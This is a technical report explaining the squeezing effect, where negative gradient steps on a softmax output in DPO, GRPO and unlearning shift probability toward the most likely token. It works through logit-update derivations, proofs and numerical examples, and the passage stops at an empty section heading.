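# The Squeezing Effect of Negative Gradient Steps in Softmax Models

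## Softmax outputs and training that pushes probability down

The squeezing effect is a shift in the output probabilities of a language model, or of any classifier built the same way, that occurs when training makes one output less likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, came to it while studying direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. They tracked the probabilities of the preferred response, the rejected response, rephrasings of both, answers to other prompts and strings of random words. All of these fell during training. Since probabilities sum to one, other outputs must have become more likely, and Ren and Sutherland asked which ones.

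The proposed explanation is that pushing down one token sends most of its lost probability to the token that was already most likely, and that the remaining tokens can lose probability too. Over many such pushes, the model's probability concentrates further on its most likely tokens. The string made of those tokens was not among the responses tracked at first.

The probabilities of all the responses a researcher tracks can easily fall together, because they are only a handful of the possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings of twenty tokens. But it is odd that the preferred response and the random strings fell, since training was pushing the preferred response up and did not use the random strings.

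### From scores to probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, which is the context, the model computes a raw score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary. This score is the logit. Logits can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by their sum over the vocabulary makes the results add up to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

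Take a vocabulary of three tokens and the context "The sky is".

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 |
| grey | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 |
| green | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and each probability is a token's share of that sum. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. The tokens also share a denominator, so no probability can change without changing at least one other.

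If someone edits the model by hand to lower the logit of "green" from 0 to −1 and leaves the other two logits alone, the sum drops to 10.48. "Green" falls to 0.035, while "blue" rises to 0.705 and "grey" to 0.259. Both increase by the same 6 percent, so "blue" takes 0.040 of the 0.055 freed probability because it started with more. Training by gradient steps does not redistribute probability in this intuitive way, and the difference shows in what happens to "grey".

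"Green" is the target token, the one that training penalises. "Blue" is the top token, the most likely token before the penalty other than the target. "Grey" is a bystander token, one of the remaining tokens, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of these.

### Steps up and steps down

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers from which it computes its logits. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which changing the parameters increases that quantity fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a short way in this direction or the opposite one, and the learning rate η sets how far.

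A positive step makes a token y more likely by moving along the gradient of its log-probability, log p_y. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate responses from a dataset, uses only positive steps, which raise the log-probability of each response token given the text before it. Practitioners usually describe this, equivalently, as gradient descent on the loss −log p_y. In the three-token example, a positive step on "grey" with η = 1, acting directly on the logits, changes the probabilities of "blue", "grey" and "green" from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.362, 0.551 and 0.087. Both of the other tokens lose probability, "blue" far more than "green".

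A negative step moves against the same gradient and makes y less likely. Many authors call this "gradient ascent", because lowering the log-probability raises the loss, while others call it "negative gradient".

Unlike the edit by hand, a negative step also changes the other logits. It lowers the target's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the work with Sutherland, explains this intuitively by noting that a fraction shrinks when its numerator falls or its denominator grows. The exponential is steepest where it is already large, so a given increase enlarges the softmax denominator most when applied to the highest logit. In the example, adding 0.1 to the logit of "blue" adds 0.78 to the sum, while adding 0.1 to the logit of "grey" adds only 0.29. The steepest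 decrease in the probability of "green" therefore involves raising the logit of "blue". This also enlarges the denominator for "grey", whose probability rises or falls depending on whether its numerator or the denominator grows by the larger proportion.

The sign convention here differs from the one in the original paper. Ren and Sutherland use a single formula for both kinds of step and make the learning rate negative for a penalty, with η = −0.5 in their small demonstrations. From here on, η is always positive, and a penalty is called a "negative step".

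### Where training takes negative steps

Many training methods multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability by a coefficient and add up the results, a template described in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1. Other methods compute it from preferences or rewards, and when it is negative, the model takes a negative gradient step. Ren lists preference training, reinforcement learning and unlearning as examples, and says gradient ascent is the ready-made tool whenever a model has to suppress or forget something.

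*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents DPO, a method for learning from human preferences without a separate reward model, which is a second network that learns to predict which responses people like. Each update takes a positive step on the preferred response and a negative step on the rejected one. The update is larger when the model, measured against a frozen reference copy, still ranks the rejected response above the preferred one.

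Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, has the model generate a group of answers to the same question. A reward model or an automatic check scores the answers, and the method subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Tokens in above-average answers get positive steps and tokens in below-average answers get negative ones. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the direction of the step therefore depends on the other answers in the group, so the same middling answer gets a positive step in a weak group and a negative step in a strong one.

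Unlearning aims to remove the influence of certain training data, such as private or copyrighted text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as a model that behaves as if it had trained only on the "retain set", without the "forget set". Retraining from scratch would achieve this but usually costs too much, so the basic shortcut is to take negative gradient steps on the forget set.

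DPO pairs every negative step with a positive one, and in GRPO any group with below-average answers also has above-average ones. The simplest form of unlearning uses only negative steps. Many practical versions add positive steps on the retain set, but these train on other text, so they do not directly counteract the penalty in the context where it applies.

### Where the responses come from, and how peaked the model is

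Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy because it determines what to output. Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current model and off-policy when they come from another source, such as people, another model, or a dataset collected earlier. GRPO is on-policy or close to it, because the answers come from a recent copy of the model. DPO can be either. Rafailov and colleagues describe a pipeline that samples both responses from the reference model, but they add that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets. Ren and Sutherland studied the off-policy form.

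The distinction matters for squeezing because it affects how likely the target token is before the step. A response sampled from the model consists mostly of tokens that already had a reasonable probability. A response from another source may contain tokens the model gave almost no probability, and Ren and Sutherland found that squeezing was most severe when the penalty fell on such tokens.

An off-policy response can still be likely under the model. The text in a forget set is off-policy because it comes from a dataset, but the model has trained on it and may well assign it a very high probability when unlearning begins. The softmax gradient depends on the target's probability, and the source of the response is only a rough guide to that probability.

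A distribution is peaked when a few tokens hold most of the probability and flat when many tokens share it. A good model's distribution should be sharply peaked after "The capital of France is" and much flatter after "My favourite film is". The usual measure of flatness is entropy, H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the three-token example has an entropy of 0.83, compared with 1.10 for three equal probabilities. Other common measures of the distribution's shape are the probability of the most likely token and the total probability of the top ten.

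As Ren and Sutherland stress, fine-tuning nearly always starts from a pretrained model, and pretraining leaves most contexts with a small set of plausible next tokens and a very long tail of implausible ones. In the textbook case, the starting distribution is flat, and the probability taken from a penalized token spreads evenly over the others. Such flat distributions are rare in the models people fine-tune.

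### The name and some earlier reports

Ren and Sutherland first posted their paper in July 2024, and it appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The abstract of the conference version uses the term "squeezing effect". Other researchers soon used it outside DPO. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses the squeezing effect to explain cases in which a model only seems to have forgotten something, and *SPS* (2026) applies the term to reinforcement learning with GRPO.

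The meaning of "squeezing effect" has shifted a little between papers. *SPS* defines it through negative updates to low-probability tokens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) treats it as a pathology that sets in once rejected responses have become extremely unlikely, and stresses that negative updates themselves are a normal part of learning from preferences. Ren and Sutherland also regard the low-probability case as the worst, but their description covers any negative step on a softmax output, including a step on a likely token. This report uses the wider sense because it leaves open how much harm a given step does. The squeezing effect here means the movement of probability toward the top token that a negative step causes, often at the expense of the bystanders.

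Researchers had reported that language models grow more peaked under reinforcement learning before the squeezing effect was named. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English translation system with REINFORCE, a method that samples outputs from the model and weights the gradient step on each by its reward. Average entropy was 3.45 over a sample of 1,000 contexts before this training and 2.82 over a second sample of 1,000 after it. The most likely token also tended to gain probability.

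Choshen and colleagues attribute this to a different mechanism. A model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so those tokens receive most of the rewards and become more likely, even when better tokens rank lower. To test whether the reward signal itself was responsible, they simulated a softmax over 30,715 tokens and gave every token a reward of 1, which makes the expected change to the logits exactly zero. A single step still lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85, and the ten most likely tokens gained probability far more often than they lost it. Because every reward was positive, the simulation involved no negative steps.

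A model can therefore sharpen without any squeezing, so a drop in entropy during reinforcement learning is weak evidence of squeezing unless the experiment separates the effects of penalties from those of rewards. Sharpening also does not explain the other effects of training. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) confirmed that methods of this kind generally made translation models more peaked, but the gains in translation quality did not correspond to the gains in peakedness. For example, rescaling the rewards improved the translations without making the model more peaked than the unscaled method did.

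## What one negative step does to every token

When someone lowers the logit of "green" by hand, "blue" and "grey" both gain 6 percent. When training takes a negative step on "green", "grey" loses probability. The difference comes from the denominator of the softmax, Z = Σ_j exp(z_j). Taking the logarithm of the target's probability, exp(z_y)/Z, turns the division into a subtraction:

log p_y = z_y − log Z

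This expression gets smaller if z_y falls or log Z rises, and the gradient has a term for each. The other tokens' logits appear only in Z, so a negative step changes them only through the log Z term.

### The update to the logits

Raising one logit z_i changes only one term of the sum Z, exp(z_i), which grows at a rate equal to its own size. Log Z therefore grows at the rate exp(z_i)/Z, which is the token's probability p_i. If "blue" has a probability of 0.665, adding 0.01 to its logit adds about 0.00665 to log Z.

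The gradient of z_y is 1 for the target's logit and 0 for every other logit. Subtracting the gradient of log Z leaves 1 − p_y for the target and −p_i for any other token i. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, go through the same derivation for reinforcement learning. A negative step of size η moves against this gradient:

- The target's logit falls by η(1 − p_y).
- The logit of every other token i rises by η p_i.

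The target's logit z_y falls by slightly less than η because it appears in both terms of log p_y = z_y − log Z. The first term lowers it by η, and the second raises it by η p_y.

*STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers positive and negative steps with one rule, which multiplies the gradient by the advantage. In GRPO, the advantage is an answer's normalised score. A negative advantage produces the update above, scaled by the advantage's absolute value.

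The probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − p_y, so their logits rise by η(1 − p_y) in total, as much as the target's logit falls. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) derives this balance and uses it to justify measuring an update's strength by the target's logit alone. That measure captures the total rise but not how it is divided among the other tokens, which is what matters for squeezing.

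In the three-token example with η = 1, the negative step lowers the logit of "green" from 0 to −0.91 and raises those of "blue" from 2 to 2.67 and "grey" from 1 to 1.24. Z grows from 11.11 to 18.25. The new probabilities are 0.788 for "blue", 0.190 for "grey" and 0.022 for "green". The probability of "grey" was 0.245 before the step, so it fell even though its logit rose.

All of this assumes that the step acts directly on the logits. A real network computes its logits from weights that many tokens and contexts share, which changes how much the step affects each token.

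### Why the largest logit rises most, and what a larger denominator does

The step raises the top token's logit most because raising that logit increases Z most. Ren gives an extreme example in which the target's logit is −10 and a rival's is 10. The rival has nearly all the probability, so raising its logit by one unit adds nearly one unit to log Z and takes nearly one unit off log p_y. Lowering the target's logit by one unit has about the same effect on log p_y, so the gradient moves the two logits by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions.

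For every token, the change in its own logit competes with the change in log Z:

new p_i / old p_i = exp(rise in z_i − rise in log Z)

In the three-token example, log Z rises by 0.50. The logit of "blue" rises by more than that, 0.67, so "blue" gains probability. "Grey" loses probability because its logit rises by only 0.24.

This is also why a rising logit does not guarantee a rising probability. In their discussion of the squeeze effect, Peng and colleagues prove that a penalty on a less likely token raises the top token's logit more than any other. But Z may rise too, so proving that the top token's probability rises requires the further argument from Ren and Sutherland given below.

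The dominant token gains probability relative to the others because its own logit rises the most. *SPS* gets this mechanism slightly wrong. It claims that a larger normalising constant, Z, reduces the probability of nearly all tokens, and that this favours dominant tokens because their relative reduction is smallest. But dividing by a larger Z reduces every token's probability by the same proportion. The paper's appendix then attempts a proof in which only the target's logit moves, as in the edit by hand from the previous section. Z shrinks in that case, and the appendix's own formula makes every other token more likely, although the text concludes that they all become less likely. The proof cannot establish the squeezing effect because it leaves out the rises in the other logits that cause it.

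### How the gaps between the other tokens change

The denominator drops out when two tokens are compared with each other. The ratio p_i/p_j equals exp(z_i − z_j), so its logarithm is just the difference between two logits. If neither i nor j is the target, a negative step adds η p_i to one logit and η p_j to the other:

change in log(p_i / p_j) = η(p_i − p_j)

After a negative step, the more likely of any two non-target tokens pulls further ahead of the other, and two equally likely tokens stay equal, so their order never changes. This holds exactly for a step of any size, regardless of which other token is the target.

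A negative step raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. Because of the exponential in the softmax, a larger rise in a token's logit gives it a larger percentage gain in probability. The model therefore keeps its ranking of the alternatives, but the gaps between them widen. The ratios between them would stay fixed if the step instead shared out the freed *probability* in proportion to current probability, as the edit by hand does. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives an update with the same proportions as the negative step, describes it as reallocating logits to the other tokens according to their current probabilities, and argues that this preserves diversity. That could still be right in practice, because the penalised token may have held so much probability that losing it outweighs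 the wider gaps.

### Three worked cases

The effect of a negative step depends on which token it targets. Suppose the context "The sky is" has five possible continuations with probabilities 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The table shows the result of one negative step with η = 1 on the least likely token, "green", and of the same step on the most likely token, "blue". The last two columns show the step on "green" from a flat starting distribution. The numbers were calculated for this report from the update rule.

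| Token | Peaked start | Penalty on "green" | Penalty on "blue" | Flat start | Penalty on "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.800 | 0.894 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.229 |
| grey | 0.120 | 0.068 | 0.155 | 0.200 | 0.229 |
| clear | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.060 | 0.200 | 0.229 |
| dark | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.200 | 0.229 |
| green | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.200 | 0.084 |
| Change in log Z | | +0.689 | −0.135 | | +0.065 |

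Penalising "green" in the peaked distribution raises the probability of "blue" by 0.094. Only 0.008 of that gain comes from "green", which had just 0.010 to lose. The remaining 0.086 comes from "grey", "clear" and "dark", which each lose roughly half their probability even though training did not penalise them.

Penalizing "blue" gives a result much closer to what one would expect. "Blue" loses 0.050 of probability and every other token gains, even "green". "Grey", the most likely token apart from the target, gains 0.035 of the 0.050. Log Z falls because the exponential of "blue", which made up most of Z, has shrunk. The step also raises the other four logits, but their exponentials are too small to offset the fall.

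Entropy starts at 0.71 in both cases. It falls to 0.44 after the penalty on "green" but rises to 0.81 after the penalty on "blue". So a negative step can make the distribution more or less peaked, depending on which token it penalizes.

In both cases, the other tokens gain the probability that the target loses, and the gaps between them widen, but the amounts differ. When "green" is the target, it has almost no probability to lose, so the combined probability of the other four only rises from 0.990 to 0.998, but "blue" goes from 6.7 times as likely as "grey" to 13.2 times. When "blue" is the target, the combined probability of the other four rises by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.25. The gaps between them barely widen, because their probabilities were all small and so their logits rose by similar amounts. "Grey" goes from 2.40 times as likely as "clear" to 2.57 times, and this ratio changes by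 exactly the same amount when "green" is the target.

In the flat distribution, the four other tokens start with equal probabilities, so the step has no gaps between them to widen. They stay equal, and each gains a quarter of the probability that "green" loses. This even split is the textbook picture of a penalty, but it depends on the four tokens starting equal.

The large step size, η = 1, makes the changes bigger but does not create the pattern. With η = 0.01, penalizing "green" in the peaked distribution raises "blue" by 0.0012, and the other three tokens still lose probability. "Green" accounts for 0.0002 of the gain, or about 13 percent, compared with 9 percent at η = 1.

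Ren and Sutherland demonstrate the same contrast using logistic regression with 50 classes and η = 0.5. In this model, one layer of weights turns a fixed list of features into logits. When every class starts with a probability near 0.02, penalising class 42 spreads its lost probability evenly over the others. They then start from a distribution in which only classes 5 to 11 are likely, with class 11 the most likely. Penalising class 11 moves its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and leaves the unlikely classes almost unchanged. Penalising class 42, which now starts at about 0.00001, greatly raises the probability of class 11 and lowers that of every other class, including classes 6, 9 and 10, which had gained when class 11 was penalised.

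### What Ren and Sutherland prove

According to Ren and Sutherland, a negative step is guaranteed to lower the target's probability and raise the top token's probability. Both results follow from a lemma, a preliminary result, about the ratio between a token's new and old probability. Proving the lemma requires only the logit update and some rearranging.

Write Δz_j for the change in the logit of token j. The new probability of token i is exp(z_i + Δz_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j + Δz_j) over all tokens. Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(Δz_i) leaves exp(z_i) on top, as in the old probability, so the ratio of new to old is

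new p_i / old p_i = Σ_j exp(z_j) / Σ_j β_j exp(z_j), where β_j = exp(Δz_j − Δz_i)

Each β_j compares the movement of token j's logit with the movement of token i's. It is above 1 if j's logit rose more and below 1 if it rose less. Dividing both sums by Z gives a version that is easier to read:

new p_i / old p_i = 1 / Σ_j p_j β_j

The sum is an average of the β_j, weighted by the tokens' old probabilities. Token i becomes more likely if this average is below 1 and less likely if it is above 1.

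**The target falls.** Let i be the target y. Its own β is 1. For any other token j, Δz_j − Δz_y = η p_j + η(1 − p_y), which is positive because p_j is positive and p_y is below 1. Every other β is therefore above 1, so the average is above 1 and the target's probability falls.

**The top token rises.** Let i be the top token, with probability p_top. Its β is again 1. For any token j other than the top token and the target, the difference is η(p_j − p_top). This is at most 0 because p_top is the largest probability outside the target, so β is at most 1 for these tokens. For the target, the difference is −η(1 − p_y) − η p_top, which is negative, so its β is below 1. The average is therefore below 1, and the top token's probability rises.

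The paper's proof describes every β other than the target's as smaller than 1, which is not quite right because the top token's β equals 1. The conclusion still holds because the target's β is strictly less than 1 and a softmax never gives the target a probability of exactly zero. If several tokens tie for the top, the argument applies to each of them, so all their probabilities rise.

Both guarantees hold for any step size, vocabulary size or shape of the distribution, provided the logits move in the proportions given by the update rule. This condition is met exactly in the logistic regression that Ren and Sutherland analyse, where the length of the feature vector only rescales η.

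The second guarantee is also weaker than the paper's claim that the lost probability goes "largely" to the top token. The proof shows only that the top token gains. Combined with the rule for ratios, this implies that no other token gains more, because the top token has both the largest percentage gain and the largest starting probability. But the top token need not receive most of what the target loses. In the flat case above, each of the four tied tokens receives only a quarter of it.

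### Why the rest are only trends

Ren and Sutherland call their other three statements trends:

- Likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely ones tend to lose.
- A more peaked distribution squeezes more.
- A less likely target makes squeezing worse.

The lemma shows why a bystander's probability isn't guaranteed to rise or to fall. The average for a bystander includes β values above and below 1. Tokens likelier than the bystander have β above 1 because their logits rose more, while the target and any less likely tokens have β below 1. The direction of the change depends on how much probability each group holds.

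The logit of "clear" rises by 0.05 whether the target is "green" or "blue", but its probability falls in the first case and rises in the second. When "green" is the target, "blue" holds 0.80 of the weight and has a β of 2.12. The average β is 1.90, so "clear" keeps only 53 percent of its probability. When "blue" is the target, the same 0.80 of the weight has a β of 0.78. The average β is then 0.83, and the probability of "clear" rises by 20 percent.

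For a very peaked distribution, Ren and Sutherland approximate the average by the top token's term alone. A bystander's ratio is then roughly exp(−η(p_top − p_i)), which is below 1 for every bystander less likely than the top token. With "green" as the target, this gives 0.51 for "grey", while the exact value is 0.57. The approximation correctly predicts a decrease but somewhat overstates it. It fails if the target holds most of the probability, as "blue" does in the second case, because it then omits the largest term.

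The first trend also has exceptions. After the penalty on "blue", even "green" gains probability, although it was the least likely of the five tokens. The threshold between bystanders that gain and those that lose depends on the whole distribution.

### Positive steps

A positive step reverses the signs in the update. The target's logit rises by η(1 − p_y), and every other logit falls by η p_i, so the logit of the most likely other token falls the most. The two guarantees also reverse, by the same proof with the signs changed, so the target's probability always rises and that of the most likely other token always falls. The gaps between the other tokens narrow, since log(p_i/p_j) shrinks by η(p_i − p_j).

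Zhu and colleagues write that a positive step suppresses all other tokens, including alternatives that might also be correct. Ren and Sutherland likewise find in their 50-class demonstration that a positive step raises its target and lowers every other class, and they call this pattern quite consistent across settings. The pattern always holds for logits but not always for probabilities, because the softmax denominator can shrink as well as grow.

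A positive step on "green" in the peaked distribution, again with η = 1, is an exception. "Blue" falls from 0.800 to 0.642, and "green" rises from 0.010 to 0.048, gaining less than a quarter of the probability that "blue" loses. "Grey" rises from 0.120 to 0.190, and "clear" and "dark" rise too, although the step lowered the logits of all three. Their probabilities rise because lowering the logit of "blue" by 0.80 shrinks Z enough to outweigh the drops in their own logits.

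A positive step on "blue" behaves as Zhu and colleagues describe, raising the probability of "blue" from 0.800 to 0.842 and lowering that of each of the other four tokens. Rewarding the most likely token and penalizing an unlikely one therefore both raise the most likely token's probability, but in this example penalizing "green" raises the probability of "blue" more than twice as much as rewarding "blue" directly.

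## When the effect is strong and when it disappears

The lemma from Ren and Sutherland determines whether a bystander (non-target) token gains or loses probability, but it requires a separate weighted average for each bystander. For small steps, the rule is simpler because all bystanders share one threshold. A bystander gains probability if it starts above the threshold and loses it if it starts below.

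### The threshold

A non-target token becomes more likely when the rise in its logit, η p_i, exceeds the rise in log Z. For a small step, the rise in log Z is the sum of all the logit changes, each multiplied by that token's probability. Every non-target token j therefore adds η p_j² to log Z. The target's logit falls by η(1 − p_y), which takes away η(p_y − p_y²). Together this gives

rise in log Z ≈ η(C(p) − p_y), where C(p) = Σ_j p_j²

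and the probability of a non-target token changes by

Δp_i ≈ η p_i (p_i + p_y − C(p))

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for reinforcement learning, with a sign that covers both rewards and penalties. (This is Zhichen Ren, not the Yi Ren who named the squeezing effect.) A token's probability rises if it is greater than C(p) − p_y.

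C(p), the concentration of the distribution, is the chance that two tokens drawn independently from the model are the same. It is also the average probability of a token the model samples. It ranges from 1/V, when all V tokens are equally likely, to nearly 1, when one token has almost all the probability. In the peaked distribution after "The sky is", C(p) is 0.657, and "blue" contributes 0.64 to that total.

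The threshold matches the three worked cases:

| Start | Target | C(p) | p_y | Threshold | Tokens that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | green | 0.657 | 0.010 | 0.647 | only "blue", at 0.800 |
| Peaked | blue | 0.657 | 0.800 | −0.143 | all four others |
| Flat | green | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 | all four others, equally |

A positive step reverses the rule, so tokens below the threshold gain, as "grey", "clear" and "dark" did when training rewarded "green".

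### More peaked distributions

A bystander loses probability whenever p_i + p_y is below the threshold C(p), which is higher for more peaked distributions. Once the top token holds more than about 0.62 of the probability, every bystander loses, whichever other token training penalises. This is because the bystander and the target together hold at most 1 − p_top, while C(p) is at least p_top², and p_top² exceeds 1 − p_top when p_top is above 0.618. A good model should give the top token well over 0.62 after "The capital of France is".

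Whether a more peaked distribution squeezes more depends on whether we measure changes in log-probability or the amount of probability that moves. Suppose the top token has probability a and a very large number of rare tokens share the rest, so that C(p) is close to a². A small penalty on one rare token then cuts every bystander's probability by a proportion of about ηa², which keeps growing as a approaches 1. But the top token gains about ηa²(1 − a), which is largest when a is two thirds and shrinks to zero as a approaches 1, because the bystanders have almost no probability left to lose. Ren and Sutherland's trend that peakier distributions squeeze more therefore holds for log-probabilities, which they track in their experiments, but not for the amount of probability that moves.

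The top token can gain far more probability than the target had. Suppose one of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.5 and the others have about 0.0005 each. A negative step with η = 0.5 on a rare target token raises the top token's probability from 0.500 to 0.562. The target loses only 0.0002, so more than 99 percent of the gain comes from the other 998 tokens, which training did not penalise.

If all 1,000 tokens start with equal probability, the same step lowers the target's probability by 0.0004 and raises each of the others by less than a millionth. C(p) and p_y are both 1/V, so the threshold is zero and squeezing disappears.

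The threshold also explains Ren and Sutherland's 50-class demonstration. It is close to zero for the nearly uniform starting distribution, zero or below for the penalty on class 11, and almost exactly C(p) for the penalty on the very unlikely class 42. This is why the fairly likely classes 6, 9 and 10 lost probability only in the last case.

### Less likely targets

The target's own probability lowers the threshold, but an unlikely target barely lowers it. This is why Ren and Sutherland claim that when the target is less likely, the other tokens lose more probability and the top token gains more.

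The formula supports the first part but not the second. With the distribution and the top token fixed, p_top + p_y − C(p) is larger for a *more* likely target. In the peaked distribution with η = 1, penalising "grey" raises "blue" from 0.800 to 0.931, whereas penalising "green" raises it only to 0.894, because "grey" starts with more probability to lose.

The two cases differ in where the probability that "blue" gains comes from. When "grey" is the target, 0.094 of the 0.131 gain comes from "grey" itself, so most of the movement is what the penalty was meant to achieve. When "green" is the target, 0.086 of the 0.094 gain comes from the bystanders.

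The second part of the claim does hold when the 50-class demonstration compares an unlikely target with the most likely one. Penalising "blue" makes "grey" the top token, and "grey" gains only 0.035.

When training penalises a very unlikely token, the choice of token hardly affects the rest of the distribution. The rise in each non-target logit does not depend on the target, so the target affects the other tokens' probabilities only through its share of Z. If that share is tiny, the other probabilities change as if every logit had risen by η times its token's probability. In the peaked distribution, "blue" ends at 0.897 when training penalises "dark" and at 0.894 when it penalises "green", while "grey" ends at 0.068 and "clear" at 0.026 in both cases.

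Penalties on different rare tokens in the same context add up, because each one lowers the probability of its own target and pushes the remaining probability toward the same top token.

### Peak and valley targets

YSS and colleagues call a sampled token a peak if its probability is at least C(p) and a valley if it is below. For a peak, the threshold C(p) − p_y is zero or negative, so a small penalty makes every other token more likely. For a valley, the threshold is positive, and any other token with a probability below it becomes less likely.

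The most likely token is always a peak, and the least likely is always a valley unless all the tokens are equally likely. A token can rank high without being a peak. For example, "Grey" is the second most likely continuation in the peaked distribution, but its probability of 0.12 is far below C(p). In a flatter distribution, several tokens can be peaks at once.

YSS and colleagues counted peaks and valleys among the tokens that three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters sampled while solving mathematics problems. The models sampled valleys much less often than peaks, and in contexts with much higher entropy. So unless the mix of tokens in wrong answers is very different from that in right ones, most penalties on a model's own samples fall on peaks.

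The distinction also predicts what a penalty does to entropy. A small negative step changes the entropy H by about η B(p_y), where

B(x) = x log x + M + H(x − C(p)), and M = −Σ_i p_i² log p_i

For "green" in the peaked distribution, B is −0.32, and the entropy actually fell by 0.27 with η = 1. For "blue", B is 0.105 and the entropy rose by 0.106.

YSS and colleagues prove that B is never positive for a valley target, so to first order a penalty on a valley cannot raise entropy. They treat B as a curve in x, with the distribution held fixed. The curve bends upward, so between any two of its points it lies below the straight line that joins them. It is enough, then, to check the two ends of the valley range:

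- At x = 0, B equals the covariance between p_i and −log p_i for a token drawn from the model. This can't be positive, because −log p_i falls as p_i rises.
- At x = C(p), B equals −C(p) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and a sharpened version of it, with probabilities p_i²/C(p). This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative.

For the most likely token, by contrast, they prove that B is never negative. In this case M + H(x − C(p)) equals a weighted sum of the −log p_i, with non-negative weights that add up to x. The most likely token has the smallest −log p_i, which is −log x, so the sum is at least −x log x and B is at least zero.

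The other peaks have no such guarantee. YSS and colleagues give the example of (0.14, 0.46, 0.40), with the third token as the target. C(p) is 0.391, so the target is barely a peak, but B is −0.008 and the entropy falls slightly. Both other tokens gain probability, as the threshold predicts, but the token at 0.46 gains about ten times as much as the token at 0.14. YSS and colleagues consider such cases rare, and penalties on peaks did raise entropy in their training experiments, which a later section covers.

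The uniform distribution is another exception. All its tokens count as peaks, yet B is zero, and its entropy can only fall because it starts at the maximum. In the flat case with five tokens, entropy fell from 1.61 to 1.56.

B is lowest at x = exp(−1 − H), which is 0.18 in the peaked distribution, so the largest drop in entropy doesn't come from the rarest target either. Penalising "grey", the token closest to that value, lowers the entropy from 0.71 to 0.34, while penalising "green" lowers it to 0.44.

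If training samples the target from the model itself and penalises every sample equally, the average of B is exactly zero, because the falls in entropy from valley targets cancel the rises from peak targets. To first order, equal penalties on a model's own samples therefore have no tendency to sharpen it. A tendency appears only if the penalties depend on the token or the targets come from somewhere else.

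### Repeated penalties

A positive step raises the target's logit by η(1 − p_y), which goes to zero as the target's probability p_y approaches 1. A negative step lowers the logit by the same amount, but it also lowers p_y, so later steps grow toward the full size η and continue even after p_y has become negligible.

Meanwhile, the top token's lead over a bystander, log(p_top/p_i), grows by η(p_top − p_i) with each step. This growth approaches η as p_top approaches 1. The growth in the top token's log-odds, log(p_top/(1 − p_top)), then also approaches η, because the bystanders make up nearly all of the remaining probability.

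Five penalties in a row on "green", with η = 1, raise "blue" from 0.800 to 0.894, 0.952, 0.980, 0.992 and 0.997. The gains in probability shrink, but the gains in log-odds grow from 0.74 to 0.85, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99. "Grey", which training never penalised, falls from 0.12 to 0.002. Only a smaller step can slow this down, and some loss functions shrink the step as the target becomes less likely.

A peak target behaves differently at first, but it does not stay a peak. The table follows repeated penalties on "blue", again with η = 1:

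| Penalties so far | blue | grey | clear | C(p) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.657 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.591 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.676 | 0.209 | 0.074 | 0.507 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.297 | 0.092 | 0.415 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.398 | 0.438 | 0.110 | 0.364 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.631 | 0.114 | 0.454 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 0.813 | 0.088 | 0.673 | 0.70 |
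| 7 | 0.012 | 0.921 | 0.048 | 0.850 | 0.36 |

The first four penalties flatten the distribution. The fifth pushes "blue" below C(p), making it a valley, and from then on each penalty squeezes probability toward "grey". After seven penalties, the distribution is more peaked than at the start, and the peak has moved to "grey".

Training a model on its own samples gives some protection against the squeezing effect, because the model rarely samples a token that has become unlikely, so that token is rarely penalised again. Training on a fixed dataset lacks this protection because every pass penalises the same rejected text.

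### The remaining tokens never become more even

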